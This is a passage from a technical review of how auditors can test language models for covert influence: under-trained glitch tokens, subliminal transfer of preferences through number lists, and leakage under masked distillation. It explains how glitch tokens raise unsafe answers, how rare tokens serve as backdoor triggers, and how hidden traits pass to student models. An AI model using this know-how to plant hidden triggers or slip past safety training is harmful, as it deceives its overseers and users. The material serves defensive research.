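| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
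| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Qwen's high count fits the mismatched-text explanation, since its developers took OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer and added about 50,000 entries. More than four fifths of the tokens tested in Qwen were bad, so the 2% cutoff probably missed many others. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so an assessor can't apply one model's result to a related model.

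Land and Bartolo acknowledge errors in both directions. Some tokens that pass the prompting test still cause trouble in normal use, because the test is deliberately strict about what counts as a failure. Other tokens fail for harmless reasons, such as the model preferring the same word without its leading space.

Tokens in closed models can only be checked by prompting. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not handle many of the tokens known to be bad in open models with the same tokenizer. Some suspect tokens from Claude 2's published tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

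### Other ways of searching

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built GlitchHunter after observing that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. The tool links each token to its neighbours, looks for tight clusters, tests them and repeats. By their own measurements, up to 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens, and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens on average. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead compresses the network's internal activations to a few dimensions and trains a classifier on them, using a sample of known glitch tokens.

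Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible answers. The gradient of the entropy then indicates which of the 32 nearest tokens to try next. They gave three methods the same number of attempts on ten models and counted the glitch tokens each had found:

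| Method | Found in 1,000 attempts | Found in 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 41 | 93 |
| Land and Bartolo's ranking | 554 | 886 |
| GlitchMiner | 612 | 980 |

These are averages, and the order varies. On Llama 3.1 8B, Land and Bartolo's ranking was ahead after 1,000 attempts, but GlitchMiner was ahead after 2,000. The simple ranking found 90% as many tokens as GlitchMiner without computing any gradients, so it is a sensible place to start. An assessor interested in only a handful of names can skip the search, measure those names directly and prompt the model with them.

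### Current models and looser definitions

Recent models still have glitch tokens. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes the token " Nameeee", which DeepSeek's models interpreted sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of similar problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested the complete vocabularies of ten open models by asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

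| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

These numbers are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but this doesn't mean that tokenizers have got worse. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens for Llama 3 8B. The new count for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, is about twenty times as high even for repetition alone. The new study tests every token, includes those made of incomplete characters and requires an exact copy. It counts fragments such as its example "rastructure" as glitch tokens, though Rumbelow and Watkins would probably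 have called that one merely confused.

The two Llama 3.1 models share a tokenizer and presumably learned from much the same text, yet the smaller one fails on 6,148 more tokens. Some of the failures must therefore reflect the model's general ability, especially in spelling and counting. Failure on these tasks gives an assessor a reason to look at a token's vectors, but only the task failure and the vectors together are good evidence that the token is under-trained.

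### A bad token is not an unknown concept

The same study shows that a model can fail on a token but still handle the same text when it is split into other tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text. For example, they replaced the single token for "rastructure" with several shorter ones. They chose the best sequence for each token by testing, without changing the model's weights. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks.

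One of their examples is "fortawesome", the name of a maker of website icons. The model described a game about building forts when the name was a single token, but correctly described the icon library when the name had a space in the middle. The discussion under *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) contains a similar case. ChatGPT could not repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks but could without them, because the space before the word then made the tokenizer split it into " raw" and "download".

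The damage can extend to ordinary tasks. Tang, Qi and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested them in questions about named things, copying tasks and computer code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens. Replacing the tokens raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%.

If a one-token spelling of a concept looks under-trained, the assessor should test another spelling before concluding that the model has learned little about the concept. An attack or filter that depends on the under-trained token may fail even though the concept is accessible through another spelling.

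### What poor training allows

Glitch tokens can weaken a model's safety training. *GlitchPatch* inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4%. After the tokens were replaced, the share fell to 6.1%. The requests were worded the same both times, so the difference must come from the tokens.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same team, reports a far larger effect. Editing the embeddings of the glitch tokens cut unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87% on average. The starting rates in the two studies differ so much that the size of the effect must depend heavily on the models and on how the tokens are used. The team also found that glitch tokens caused unsafe behaviour in models with other tokenizers. Poor training of a single vocabulary entry can't fully explain this, since another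 tokenizer will often split the same string into different pieces, so the strangeness of the text may be part of the cause.

Rare tokens are also convenient for planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted backdoors in models that other people would later fine-tune as text classifiers, for instance to detect spam. They used rare letter strings as triggers because users are unlikely to type one by accident, and because later fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a string that hardly ever appears in the new data. The second reason applies even more to a token that was absent from the model's original training data.

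Model owners have also used under-trained tokens for a benign purpose, to identify copies of their models. *UTF: Undertrained Tokens as Fingerprints* (2024) describes training a model to give a fixed reply to a sequence of these tokens. If someone copies the model and offers it under another name, the owner can enter the sequence and look for the reply. The training should have little effect on normal use, since the model has no other associations with those tokens to lose.

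Some fingerprints arise unintentionally and can survive further training. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a post on EleutherAI's blog, reports that the responses of OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models to glitch tokens correlated with those of their base models. The post uses this correlation to match each instruction-tuned model to its base model. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, as one would expect if Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

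A trigger doesn't have to be rare, since Kurita and colleagues also got their attack to work with the names of technology companies, which are much more common. Measuring the advantage of a rare trigger would require training the same behaviour on rare and common tokens, with the same number of examples for each, and comparing how reliably it appears and how well it survives later training.

### Triggers and targets

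These findings are easy to misapply because they concern tokens that serve as triggers. A trigger is the input that sets off a behaviour, while a target is the concept that the model comes to treat differently. In the owl experiment, the target is "owl" and there is no special trigger, because the student prefers owls in response to ordinary questions. In subliminal prompting, the trigger would be a token such as "087" and the target would still be "owl".

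An under-trained token probably makes a better trigger but a worse target than a well-trained one. The model only has to recognise a trigger, and an under-trained token's embedding can acquire a new meaning without disturbing an old one. The model has to express a target, which usually requires existing knowledge to build on. An under-trained token's output row also points away from the hidden states that normally occur, so the model almost never produces the token.

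A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post had a program change a small share of the tokens in a paragraph about Covid to force GPT-2 to continue with a chosen token. For " 74", a few changes gave a probability of over 99.5%. The program could also force " SolidGoldMagikarp", but it did so by inserting that token wherever it could. When the commenter penalised such repetition, the program never succeeded. This was about an hour of informal testing on one old model, but the result is what one would expect if under-trained tokens are hard to elicit indirectly. Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear edits work less well for rare facts is also consistent with this.

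### Words that matter for safety

Most of the concepts that a safety auditor cares about, such as deception, power or harm, have common English names. The confirmed under-trained tokens, by contrast, are mainly user names, code fragments, runs of punctuation, leftovers from merging and long words in languages that were scarce in the training data. By Land and Bartolo's counts, only around 0.1–1% of a typical vocabulary is severely under-trained, and frequent English words are the least likely to be in that group. Glitch-token research is therefore of little help in judging how easily someone could implant a tendency to deceive.

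There are exceptions, such as words in other scripts, so the check is still worth the few minutes it takes. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scored the output rows of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found Thai tokens for everyday words such as "that", "have" and "all" at the very bottom. Miyashita did not test whether these tokens cause errors, but an auditor who wants to cover a concept in Thai should not assume that its tokens are as well trained as the English ones.

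Names are another exception. The name of a company, product or person may have its own token because one website repeated it many times, as with "davidjl", and that token can be badly trained even if the model has learned the name in another spelling. Variants with unusual capitals or punctuation can also be badly trained. For instance, OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer allows a token to start with a punctuation mark, which produced "$PostalCodesNL", a token that is under-trained in several models.

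A common word will almost certainly pass the check, so the useful result is its rank among the other tokens. If the tokens for two target concepts differ greatly in how well they were trained, one concept may be easier to manipulate for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The animal experiments of Tang, Anand and Paulo can't settle this because they used only popular one-token names.

### Clusters that look over-represented

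A concept's vocabulary could also be too prominent in a model. Miyashita looked for signs of this in the output matrix, the table of all output rows, without running the model. The method is singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix W into three factors:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of hidden states. The matching singular value in S measures how strongly that direction affects the logits overall, and the matching column of U lists its effect on each token. Miyashita took the 30 strongest directions of each model and looked at the 20 tokens with the highest values in each. To measure how closely related each group of tokens was, Miyashita averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of their output rows. A score of 1 would mean that all 20 rows point the same way.

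| Model | Highest score | Tokens in that group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.30 | punctuation and common English function words |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 0.65 | Korean characters |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | English spellings with the long s (ſ) of early printing |

Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data included a large amount of old printed text. Several directions in Qwen also contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish. These directions were present in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so the tuning had not removed them. Miyashita attributes them to over-representation in the training data, whereas glitch tokens are caused by under-representation.

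The evidence for over-representation is indirect, because Miyashita inferred it from the weights and did not count words in training data. Land and Bartolo's findings suggest that the two most striking groups were under-represented instead. They report that many under-trained tokens in the first Gemma models contain the long s, and that those in Qwen's earlier models include Korean characters that never occur in normal text. Under-trained output rows all drift in the same direction, so they would form a tight group and get a high score.

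We can't tell from the mathematics which of the two explanations is right. Reversing the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves W unchanged, so the tokens at the top of a list may be the ones that the model's usual hidden states suppress. To distinguish between the explanations, one could ask the model to repeat the tokens, or count how often they appear in an open model's training data.

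The offensive words in Qwen are harder to judge. Their groups scored below 0.20, so their rows don't point in one shared direction as those of unused tokens would. But Miyashita's results for GPT-OSS-120B show why a word's presence in a vocabulary is weak evidence of what the model learned. Chinese advertisements for lotteries and gambling have their own tokens in that model's vocabulary, yet their output rows are among the weakest in the model. The advertisements were evidently common in the text used to train the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

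If some groups of tokens really are over-represented, they could matter for covert influence. Miyashita suggests, but did not test, that a few strong directions make Gemma's choice of words easy to control, since a small change to the hidden state along one of them would raise or lower the scores of a whole group of tokens together. A concept whose token belongs to such a group might be easy to promote through the group's other tokens. This would depend on the links between tokens rather than on how well any one of them was trained.

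## Finding tokens linked to a concept

A concept may be open to influence through token entanglement. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, someone could promote owls by promoting the number. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that such links help explain how a teacher model passes a love of owls to a student model through lists of numbers. They also devised a quick test for linked tokens, which an assessor can run on any model whose logits are accessible.

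### The three-step hypothesis

Zur and colleagues think that subliminal learning happens like this:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" wherever the teacher writes something, including in lists of numbers.
2. The link between "owl" and certain number tokens raises the probability of those numbers too, so they turn up more often in the training data.
3. The student learns to give those numbers a higher probability, and the same link raises its probability of "owl".

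They attribute the links to the softmax bottleneck, but the hidden state's limited size forces only weak links. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If the model's output rows pointed in random directions, the closest of its 1,110 number tokens to "owl" would have a cosine of around 0.05, compared with 0.8 in the earlier toy example. Suppose a prompt raises the logit of "owl" by 10 by pushing the hidden state along owl's output row. A number whose row has the same length and a cosine of 0.05 gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which multiplies its probability by e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 relative to a number whose row is at a right angle to owl's. A much stronger link would have to come from how training arranged the rows.

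Weak links could still matter in subliminal learning because the student trains on so much data. Zur and colleagues cite Behrens and Zdeborová, who found that a student can recover even random class labels from a teacher's full probabilities. They suspect that about 30,000 sampled examples reveal enough of a teacher's probabilities to pass on a preference for owls.

### Prompting with the linked number

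The experimenter tells the model in a system prompt to love owls, then asks for its favourite animal. "Owl" is the most likely answer. The experimenter then looks further down the list of possible next tokens for the number with the highest probability, which was "087".

The second half of the test goes from the number to the animal. The experimenter tells the model that it loves the number 087, doesn't mention owls, and asks for its favourite animal again. Zur and colleagues call this subliminal prompting. "Owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely tokens. The largest effect they describe is for "cat", which rose from 1% to 90% when they told the model that it loves the number 23.

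These figures compare the model's answer after a number prompt with its usual answer. Attributing the difference to 23 specifically would also require the probability of "cat" after 22, 24 and many other numbers, because an instruction to love any number might change which animal the model names.

The test also involves steps outside the hypothesis it is meant to support. The softmax bottleneck concerns output rows, but in subliminal prompting the number is an input, so every layer can process its embedding before the output layer scores any animal. A link could therefore come from something the model learned about the number. For example, one of the standard pairs is "eagles" and 747, which is also the name of an airliner. Similarly, some chat models associate owls with 121, possibly because plate 121 of a nineteenth-century book on American birds shows a snowy owl.

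Rewriting the number is a good way to check whether the link depends on a particular token. Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, raised the probability of an animal from 1% to 93% with a linked number in ordinary digits. They then wrote the number in other ways:

| Form of the number | Probability of the animal |
|---|---|
| No number prompt | 1% |
| Ordinary digits | 93% |
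| Roman | 75% |
| Chinese | 71% |
| Thai | 34% |

These forms use different tokens with different output rows, so most of the effect must have come from the number's meaning. According to the paper, the effect only sometimes persists after this kind of translation, so other pairs may depend more on the token itself.

### Which model has a token for "087"?

Zur and colleagues say they got their results with Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. But according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen3 does, so its next-token probabilities can rank only the ten digits, not multi-digit numbers like "087".

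The procedure fits Llama 3 much better, and the code released with the post reportedly uses Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The post most likely combines results from two model families.

The increase in the probability of "cat" after 23 could be real in Qwen, since any text can influence a model however it is tokenized, but it is not evidence of a link between two single tokens. The pairing of "owl" with "087" could be such a link, but only in a model that has a token for 087. Velmurugan scored every digit in order in two small Qwen3 models and found no positive link between animals and three-digit numbers.

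Later in 2025, the team presented a newer version of the work, "Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning", at a NeurIPS workshop. Velmurugan credits that paper with the two-way prompting procedure and used Llama 3.1 for the main follow-up. Anyone repeating the test on another model should first check how its tokenizer splits numbers. Gemma splits them into single digits, according to a comparison in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). The two Claude models examined in *Watermark Claims Under Test* appear to group digits in threes, as Llama 3 does.

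### From prompting to training data

Subliminal prompting could predict subliminal learning with little compute if both worked on the same concepts. Zur and colleagues compared the two on 18 animals. Prompting succeeded for 12, while training on numbers had succeeded for 7 in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bear, cat and penguin, and both failed for bull, dog and lion.

The overlap is weak evidence of a link. If the two lists of successes were unrelated, one would expect 12 × 7 / 18 ≈ 4.7 animals to succeed both ways and 6 × 11 / 18 ≈ 3.7 to fail both ways, so three examples of each are no more than chance would produce. The figure of 7 also depends on what counts as success, since Nief and colleagues count only four animals as having transferred in the original experiments.

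The numbers that the teachers wrote provide more direct evidence. Zur and colleagues divided the frequency of an animal's linked numbers in data from the teacher that loved that animal by their frequency in data from other teachers. For most animals, the linked numbers were more common in data from that animal's teacher. For many of the datasets, this pattern was enough to identify the animal that the teacher loved. The pattern did not hold for some animals, such as elephant, for which subliminal learning had also had little success.

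This is compatible with the result from van der Weijden and colleagues, whose classifier could hardly tell a biased teacher's numbers from neutral ones, because an excess that is invisible in one reply can be obvious in a whole dataset. If a neutral teacher writes a certain number once in every 1,000 numbers and a biased teacher writes it 1.5 times as often, the expected count in a reply of ten numbers rises from 0.01 to 0.015, too small a difference to notice. In 10,000 such replies, it rises from 100 to 150, an increase of about five times the usual random variation.

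The excess supports the second step of the hypothesis, that the teacher's preference changes how often it writes certain numbers, but it doesn't show that the student picks up the preference from those numbers. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within the teacher's replies, or between replies, transfer fell sharply. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears in the data, so if the frequency of linked numbers carried most of the signal, the students should still have learned to love owls. The order and context of the numbers must therefore matter a great deal.

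Zur and colleagues also concluded that rare tokens only partly explain transfer, because filtering improbable tokens out of the teacher's output reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano but did not eliminate it.

### Shifts that all numbers share

A number can look linked to an animal because the prompt raised the logits of all numbers. Zur and colleagues published data for ten animals on how much each number's logit changes when a neutral prompt is replaced with a prompt to love the animal. For "peacock", the logits of the highest-ranked numbers all rose by about 9. For "octopus", even the highest-ranked number's logit fell by 0.06. For each animal, most numbers cluster around a typical shift, and the supposedly linked numbers are at the upper end of that cluster.

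Adding the same amount to every number's logit doesn't affect which number a teacher writes, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If one number's logit rises by 9.4 and the others rise by 9, that number becomes e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as likely relative to the others, just as if the shifts had been 0.4 and 0. Similarly, "octopus" could have a linked number even though all its numbers became less likely. The assessor should subtract the average shift of all the numbers before looking for ones that stand out.

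Some numbers will still stand out by chance, because the largest of 1,110 randomly varying values will usually lie more than three standard deviations above the average. A fair test is to choose the number with one set of prompts and measure its effect with differently worded ones. Some of those prompts should ask for lists of numbers, since the teacher writes such lists in subliminal learning. Zur and colleagues read the number logits just before the model names an animal, and a link found there may not exist in the middle of a number list.

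Another check is to track the logits across layers. A technique called the logit lens multiplies the hidden state after each layer by the output rows, as if it were the final hidden state. If "dolphin" and its linked numbers share a direction, their scores should rise together from layer to layer.

In an informal test on Llama 3.2 1B, the gap between the "love" prompt and the neutral prompt grew with depth for the animals' own tokens but stayed close to flat for the numbers. The test covered the same ten animals and the five most affected numbers for each. The average slope was 0.18 for the animal tokens (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.03 for the numbers (standard deviation 0.04).

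The result is evidence against the idea that the animal and number rise together, but it is not conclusive. The experiment was done in a single night and assumed that the numbers linked to an animal in the published data are also linked to it in the smaller model. The logit lens can misread early layers, because their hidden states may not yet be in a form that the output rows can decode correctly. A weak link caused by lack of space would also raise the numbers by only a small fraction of the animal's rise. With a cosine of 0.05, a slope of 0.18 for the animal would imply a slope of about 0.01 for the number, which is too small for this test to detect.

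### How well output rows predict the effect

Velmurugan tested the hypothesis on a larger scale, with 18 animals and all 1,110 number tokens in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Velmurugan put every number into the same prompt and compared the numbers with each other, which removes any effect of simply telling the model to love a number.

The first measure is whether the link works in both directions. For each animal a, Velmurugan correlated two sets of log-probabilities across the numbers n:

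r_a = corr_n( log p(n | love a), log p(a | love n) )

If the numbers that become likely under "love owls" also make "owl" likely, r is positive. The second measure takes the cosine between the animal's row and each number's row in the output layer, which depends only on the model's weights. It then correlates this cosine with log p(a | love n), the effect of the number n on the animal a. If fixed overlaps in the output layer cause the links, this correlation should be high.

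| Average over 18 animals | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two directions | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Output-row similarity and effect on the animal | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| The same, minus the average for other animals' rows | 0.155 | 0.046 |

All of the correlations are positive but small. Output-row similarity accounts for roughly 3.5% of the differences between numbers in the smaller model (0.188 squared is 0.035) and about 1.2% in the larger one. The decline from 0.188 to 0.108 occurred for 14 of the 18 animals and is too large to be due to the choice of animals alone. The decline in the first row may be due to chance.

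The last row of the table gives the correlation when similarity is measured with the output row of a different animal instead of the right one. Most of the correlation disappears in the 8B model, but more than half remains in the 70B model. Much of the correlation in the larger model therefore reflects which numbers go with animals in general, so output rows would be of little help to an auditor who wants to know which number promotes owls.

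Velmurugan then looked for the point in the network at which the number determines the animal. The method copies one hidden state between two runs of the model. In the recipient run, the prompt names one number, and in the donor run another. Halfway through the network, for instance, the experimenter replaces the recipient's hidden state at the answer position with the donor's and lets the recipient finish. The score z is the animal's logit minus the average logit of the other animals, and a regression shows which prompt the final score follows:

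z(after copying) = α + β × z(donor) + γ × z(recipient)

If β is near 1 and γ near 0, the copied state already determines the answer. If β is near 0 and γ near 1, the later layers still get their information from the recipient's prompt.

| Depth at which the state was copied | β in 8B | β in 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| about 90% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
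| about 97% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The number has had most of its effect by the middle of the 70B model, but almost none by the middle of the 8B model. The larger model's extra layers don't fully explain this difference, because with eight layers left, β was 0.59 in the 8B model and 0.95 in the 70B model. With mismatched donors, β was near zero.

In the 70B model, then, some process in the first half of the network turns the number into a leaning towards an animal, and the output rows only convert that leaning into a score. Velmurugan's experiment doesn't identify the process, and two models are too few to establish a trend with model size. But inspecting the output table will miss a link that the earlier layers create.

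Output rows seem to matter more in some kinds of training. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes teachers that prefer a certain answer letter in multiple-choice questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, token entanglement predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. However, masking the divergence tokens, where the teacher's bias changes what it writes, removed most of the transfer. Answer letters are single tokens in Qwen, so the problem with split numbers doesn't arise. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that output-row similarity predicts how much of a trait leaks to a student when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

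These findings are compatible with Velmurugan's. Training on a teacher's probabilities (soft-label training) acts directly on the output layer, whereas a number in a prompt must pass through the whole network to reach it. A weak link between output rows is therefore better evidence that a concept resists soft-label training than that it resists prompting.

### Instruction tuning and rare names

*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), which began as a blog report, is the largest test by number of animals. It ran subliminal prompting on 56 animals and divided each animal's probability after the number prompt by its probability without one. The ratio was above 1 for 52 of them but ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 3,363 for hamsters. The correlation between this ratio and the cosine between output rows was only 0.069.

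Chauhan concluded that most of the apparent effect was due to rarity. A name the model hardly ever gives has a tiny baseline probability, and dividing by it produces a huge ratio. In a regression with five factors, baseline frequency had by far the largest coefficient (−0.783), and the R² was 0.73. Chauhan inferred from this that frequency explains 78% of the variance in effect sizes.

That figure can't be right. R² is the share of variance that all the factors explain together, so no single factor can explain more than 73%. A coefficient also isn't a share of variance. If frequency were the only factor and the variables were standardized, its share would be the square of the coefficient, 0.783² ≈ 61%. When several factors are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the explained variance among them.

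Chauhan returned to the question with a co-author. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, give details of the experiment, which used Llama 3.2 1B, and revise its conclusion. They now consider the link between rarity and effect size to be largely an artefact of the ratio. Their regression was

log(p₁ / p₀) = a + b × log p₀

where p₀ is the animal's probability without the number prompt and p₁ its probability with it. Since p₀ appears on both sides, the two sides can be correlated even if p₁ has nothing to do with p₀. In that case b would be exactly −1. If the prompt multiplied every animal's probability by the same factor, b would be 0.

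Chauhan and Shah found a slope of −0.545 with an R² of 0.699. When they replaced the ratio with the difference p₁ − p₀, R² fell to 0.093, and they concluded that rarity has little effect. But differences also depend on frequency by construction. If a prompt makes every rare animal ten times as likely, an animal at 0.1% gains 0.9 percentage points and one at 0.001% gains 0.009. The regression then depends mostly on the few animals with large gains.

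The slope suggests another explanation. An instruction to love a number may simply flatten the model's probabilities over animals, making rare answers more likely and common ones less likely. Adding log p₀ to both sides of the equation shows that p₁ is proportional to p₀ raised to the power 1 − 0.545 = 0.455. An animal that was 100 times rarer than another without the number prompt was only about 8 times rarer with it (100^0.455 ≈ 8). Sampling at a temperature of 2.2 instead of 1 would have the same effect, since 1/2.2 ≈ 0.455.

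The result for dogs fits this explanation. For each animal, Chauhan and Shah took the highest ratio among the numbers they tried. For dogs this was only 0.1, so the prompts must have made "dogs" much less likely whatever the number. The very high ratios for eagles (500), hawks (452) and owls (156) may partly reflect the same flattening. One could test this by comparing each number with the average of the others, as Velmurugan's correlations do, and seeing whether rare animals still gain more.

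Chauhan and Shah report that 41 of the 56 animals rise when measured by difference and 52 when measured by ratio. These counts should match, since a ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. They must come from different numbers or different cutoffs, so the share of animals that respond is uncertain.

A firmer finding is that the effect depends on instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, 18 of 20 animals had a ratio above 1, compared with only one in the base model. The two models' output rows are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.979, so similar output rows are not enough to produce the effect. One possible reason is that instruction tuning teaches models to act on stated preferences. Another is that the base model may simply not treat "you love 087" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggest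 trying a neutral sentence such as "the number is 087", which should still work if the wording about love is not essential. Either way, the assessor should test the finished chat model, since the effect may not show up in its base model.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of animal. In Zur and colleagues' test on Qwen, the probability of "cat" rose 90-fold, while the best number for "cats" in Llama 3.2 1B raised that word's probability only 1.5-fold.

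### Ratios, differences and log-odds

A ratio can make a negligible change look dramatic. Suppose that a prompt raises one concept's probability 1,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another's only twofold, from 20% to 40%. In 10,000 answers, the first concept would appear about 10 times instead of almost never, while the second would appear 4,000 times instead of 2,000. The second change would be far more useful to someone trying to influence a model's users.

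Differences have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a strong push on a rare concept. A third measure, the change in log-odds, shows how strong the push was:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For a single token, this is its logit relative to all the other tokens combined. For comparison, the table also includes the jump of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

| Before | After | Ratio | Difference in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
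|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 89 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 1.0 |

The first two rows have nearly the same change in log-odds, but the first concept remains rare while the second comes to dominate the model's answers. The first concept remains rare after this push because it was so rare to begin with. A second push of the same size would raise it from 0.1% to 50%.

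It is therefore best to record the probabilities before and after, so that anyone can calculate all three measures. The difference shows how much the model's behaviour changed, and the log-odds allow a fairer comparison between common and rare concepts. However, the log-odds don't correct for flattening, which also raises them for rare names.

To isolate a link between one concept and one number, the assessor can subtract what each does on average. If L(a, n) is the log-odds of animal a after a prompt to love number n, the specific link is

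link(a, n) = L(a, n) − average of L(a, ·) over numbers − average of L(·, n) over animals + overall average

The first subtraction corrects for how popular the animal is after any number prompt, including the effect of flattening. The second corrects for any tendency of this number to promote animals in general. For example, if 087 raises the log-odds of "owl" by 0.4 compared with the average number, but raises the log-odds of the average animal by 0.3, only 0.1 of the increase is specific to owls.

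Testing a concept such as "deception" would mean comparing it with other abstract nouns, using a question that such a noun can answer. Zur and colleagues expect such concepts to be linked to clusters of tokens, such as "harmful", "hack" and "exploit", and note that there is no established method for finding these clusters. Searching one number at a time could miss them, so failing to find a linked number is weak evidence that an abstract concept is safe from covert manipulation.

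## Testing whether a preference passes to a student when its token is removed

Covert influence can also pass through related words. If a teacher model favours the word "seven", its probabilities for "eight" and "nine" probably change too, and a student that copies those probabilities might come to favour "seven" as well. In June 2026, Tamas Madl tested this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* using masked distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities but the training loss leaves out the favoured token. A developer who distrusts a teacher might take the same precaution, for instance by removing a brand name from the loss, but the experiments show that this gives little protection.

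### Removing one token from the loss

Madl mainly used two small models, Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. To make a teacher, Madl fine-tuned one of them to raise the probability of a single token, such as a number word or an animal's name. Madl stopped fine-tuning once that probability reached about 20% on held-out prompts, so that the teacher could still write fluently.

Each student started as a copy of the original model and was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on sequences of random tokens. Some students were trained to match the teacher's whole distribution. For the others, the loss excluded the favoured token from both models' distributions, so it gave no signal to make that token more or less likely.

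The removed token's probability on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. Across five teachers with different seeds, the Pythia average was 0.51, with a range of 0.49 to 0.57. Pythia students that trained on the whole distribution reached 0.93, so removing the token cut the effect by less than half. The appendix describes the leak as a peak probability, so a typical value may be lower.

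When Madl stored all the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the leak fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in a Qwen run. Rounding apparently erases the small adjustments that add up to the leak. An assessor who runs the test in this format could therefore wrongly conclude that a concept is safe. Ordinary mixed-precision training, which keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, left the leak intact.

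### Why the removed token still rises

A simplified calculation shows how a token can gain probability without appearing in the loss. Let t be the removed token, and let q_T(i) and q_S(i) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for each other token i, rescaled to add up to 1. If training could adjust the hidden state h directly, one step of gradient descent would change it by

Δh = η × Σ (q_T(i) − q_S(i)) × w_i, for all i ≠ t

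where η is the learning rate and w_i is the output row of token i. The logit of the removed token is w_t · h, so it changes by

Δz_t = η × Σ (q_T(i) − q_S(i)) × (w_t · w_i), for all i ≠ t

The removed token's logit therefore rises if the teacher favours tokens whose output rows point in a similar direction to the removed token's row, even if that row doesn't change. In real training, the update changes the weights that produce the hidden state, but the principle is the same.

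The earlier toy vocabulary illustrates this. The output rows were (1, 0) for "owl", (0.8, 0.6) for "087" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "cat". Suppose that the teacher's hidden state is (2, 0), the student starts at (0, 0) and the loss leaves out "owl". Of the two remaining tokens, the teacher gives "087" 94% and "cat" 6%. The student matches this split when its hidden state reaches (1.96, −0.28):

| Token | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
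|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 58% | 33% | 62% |
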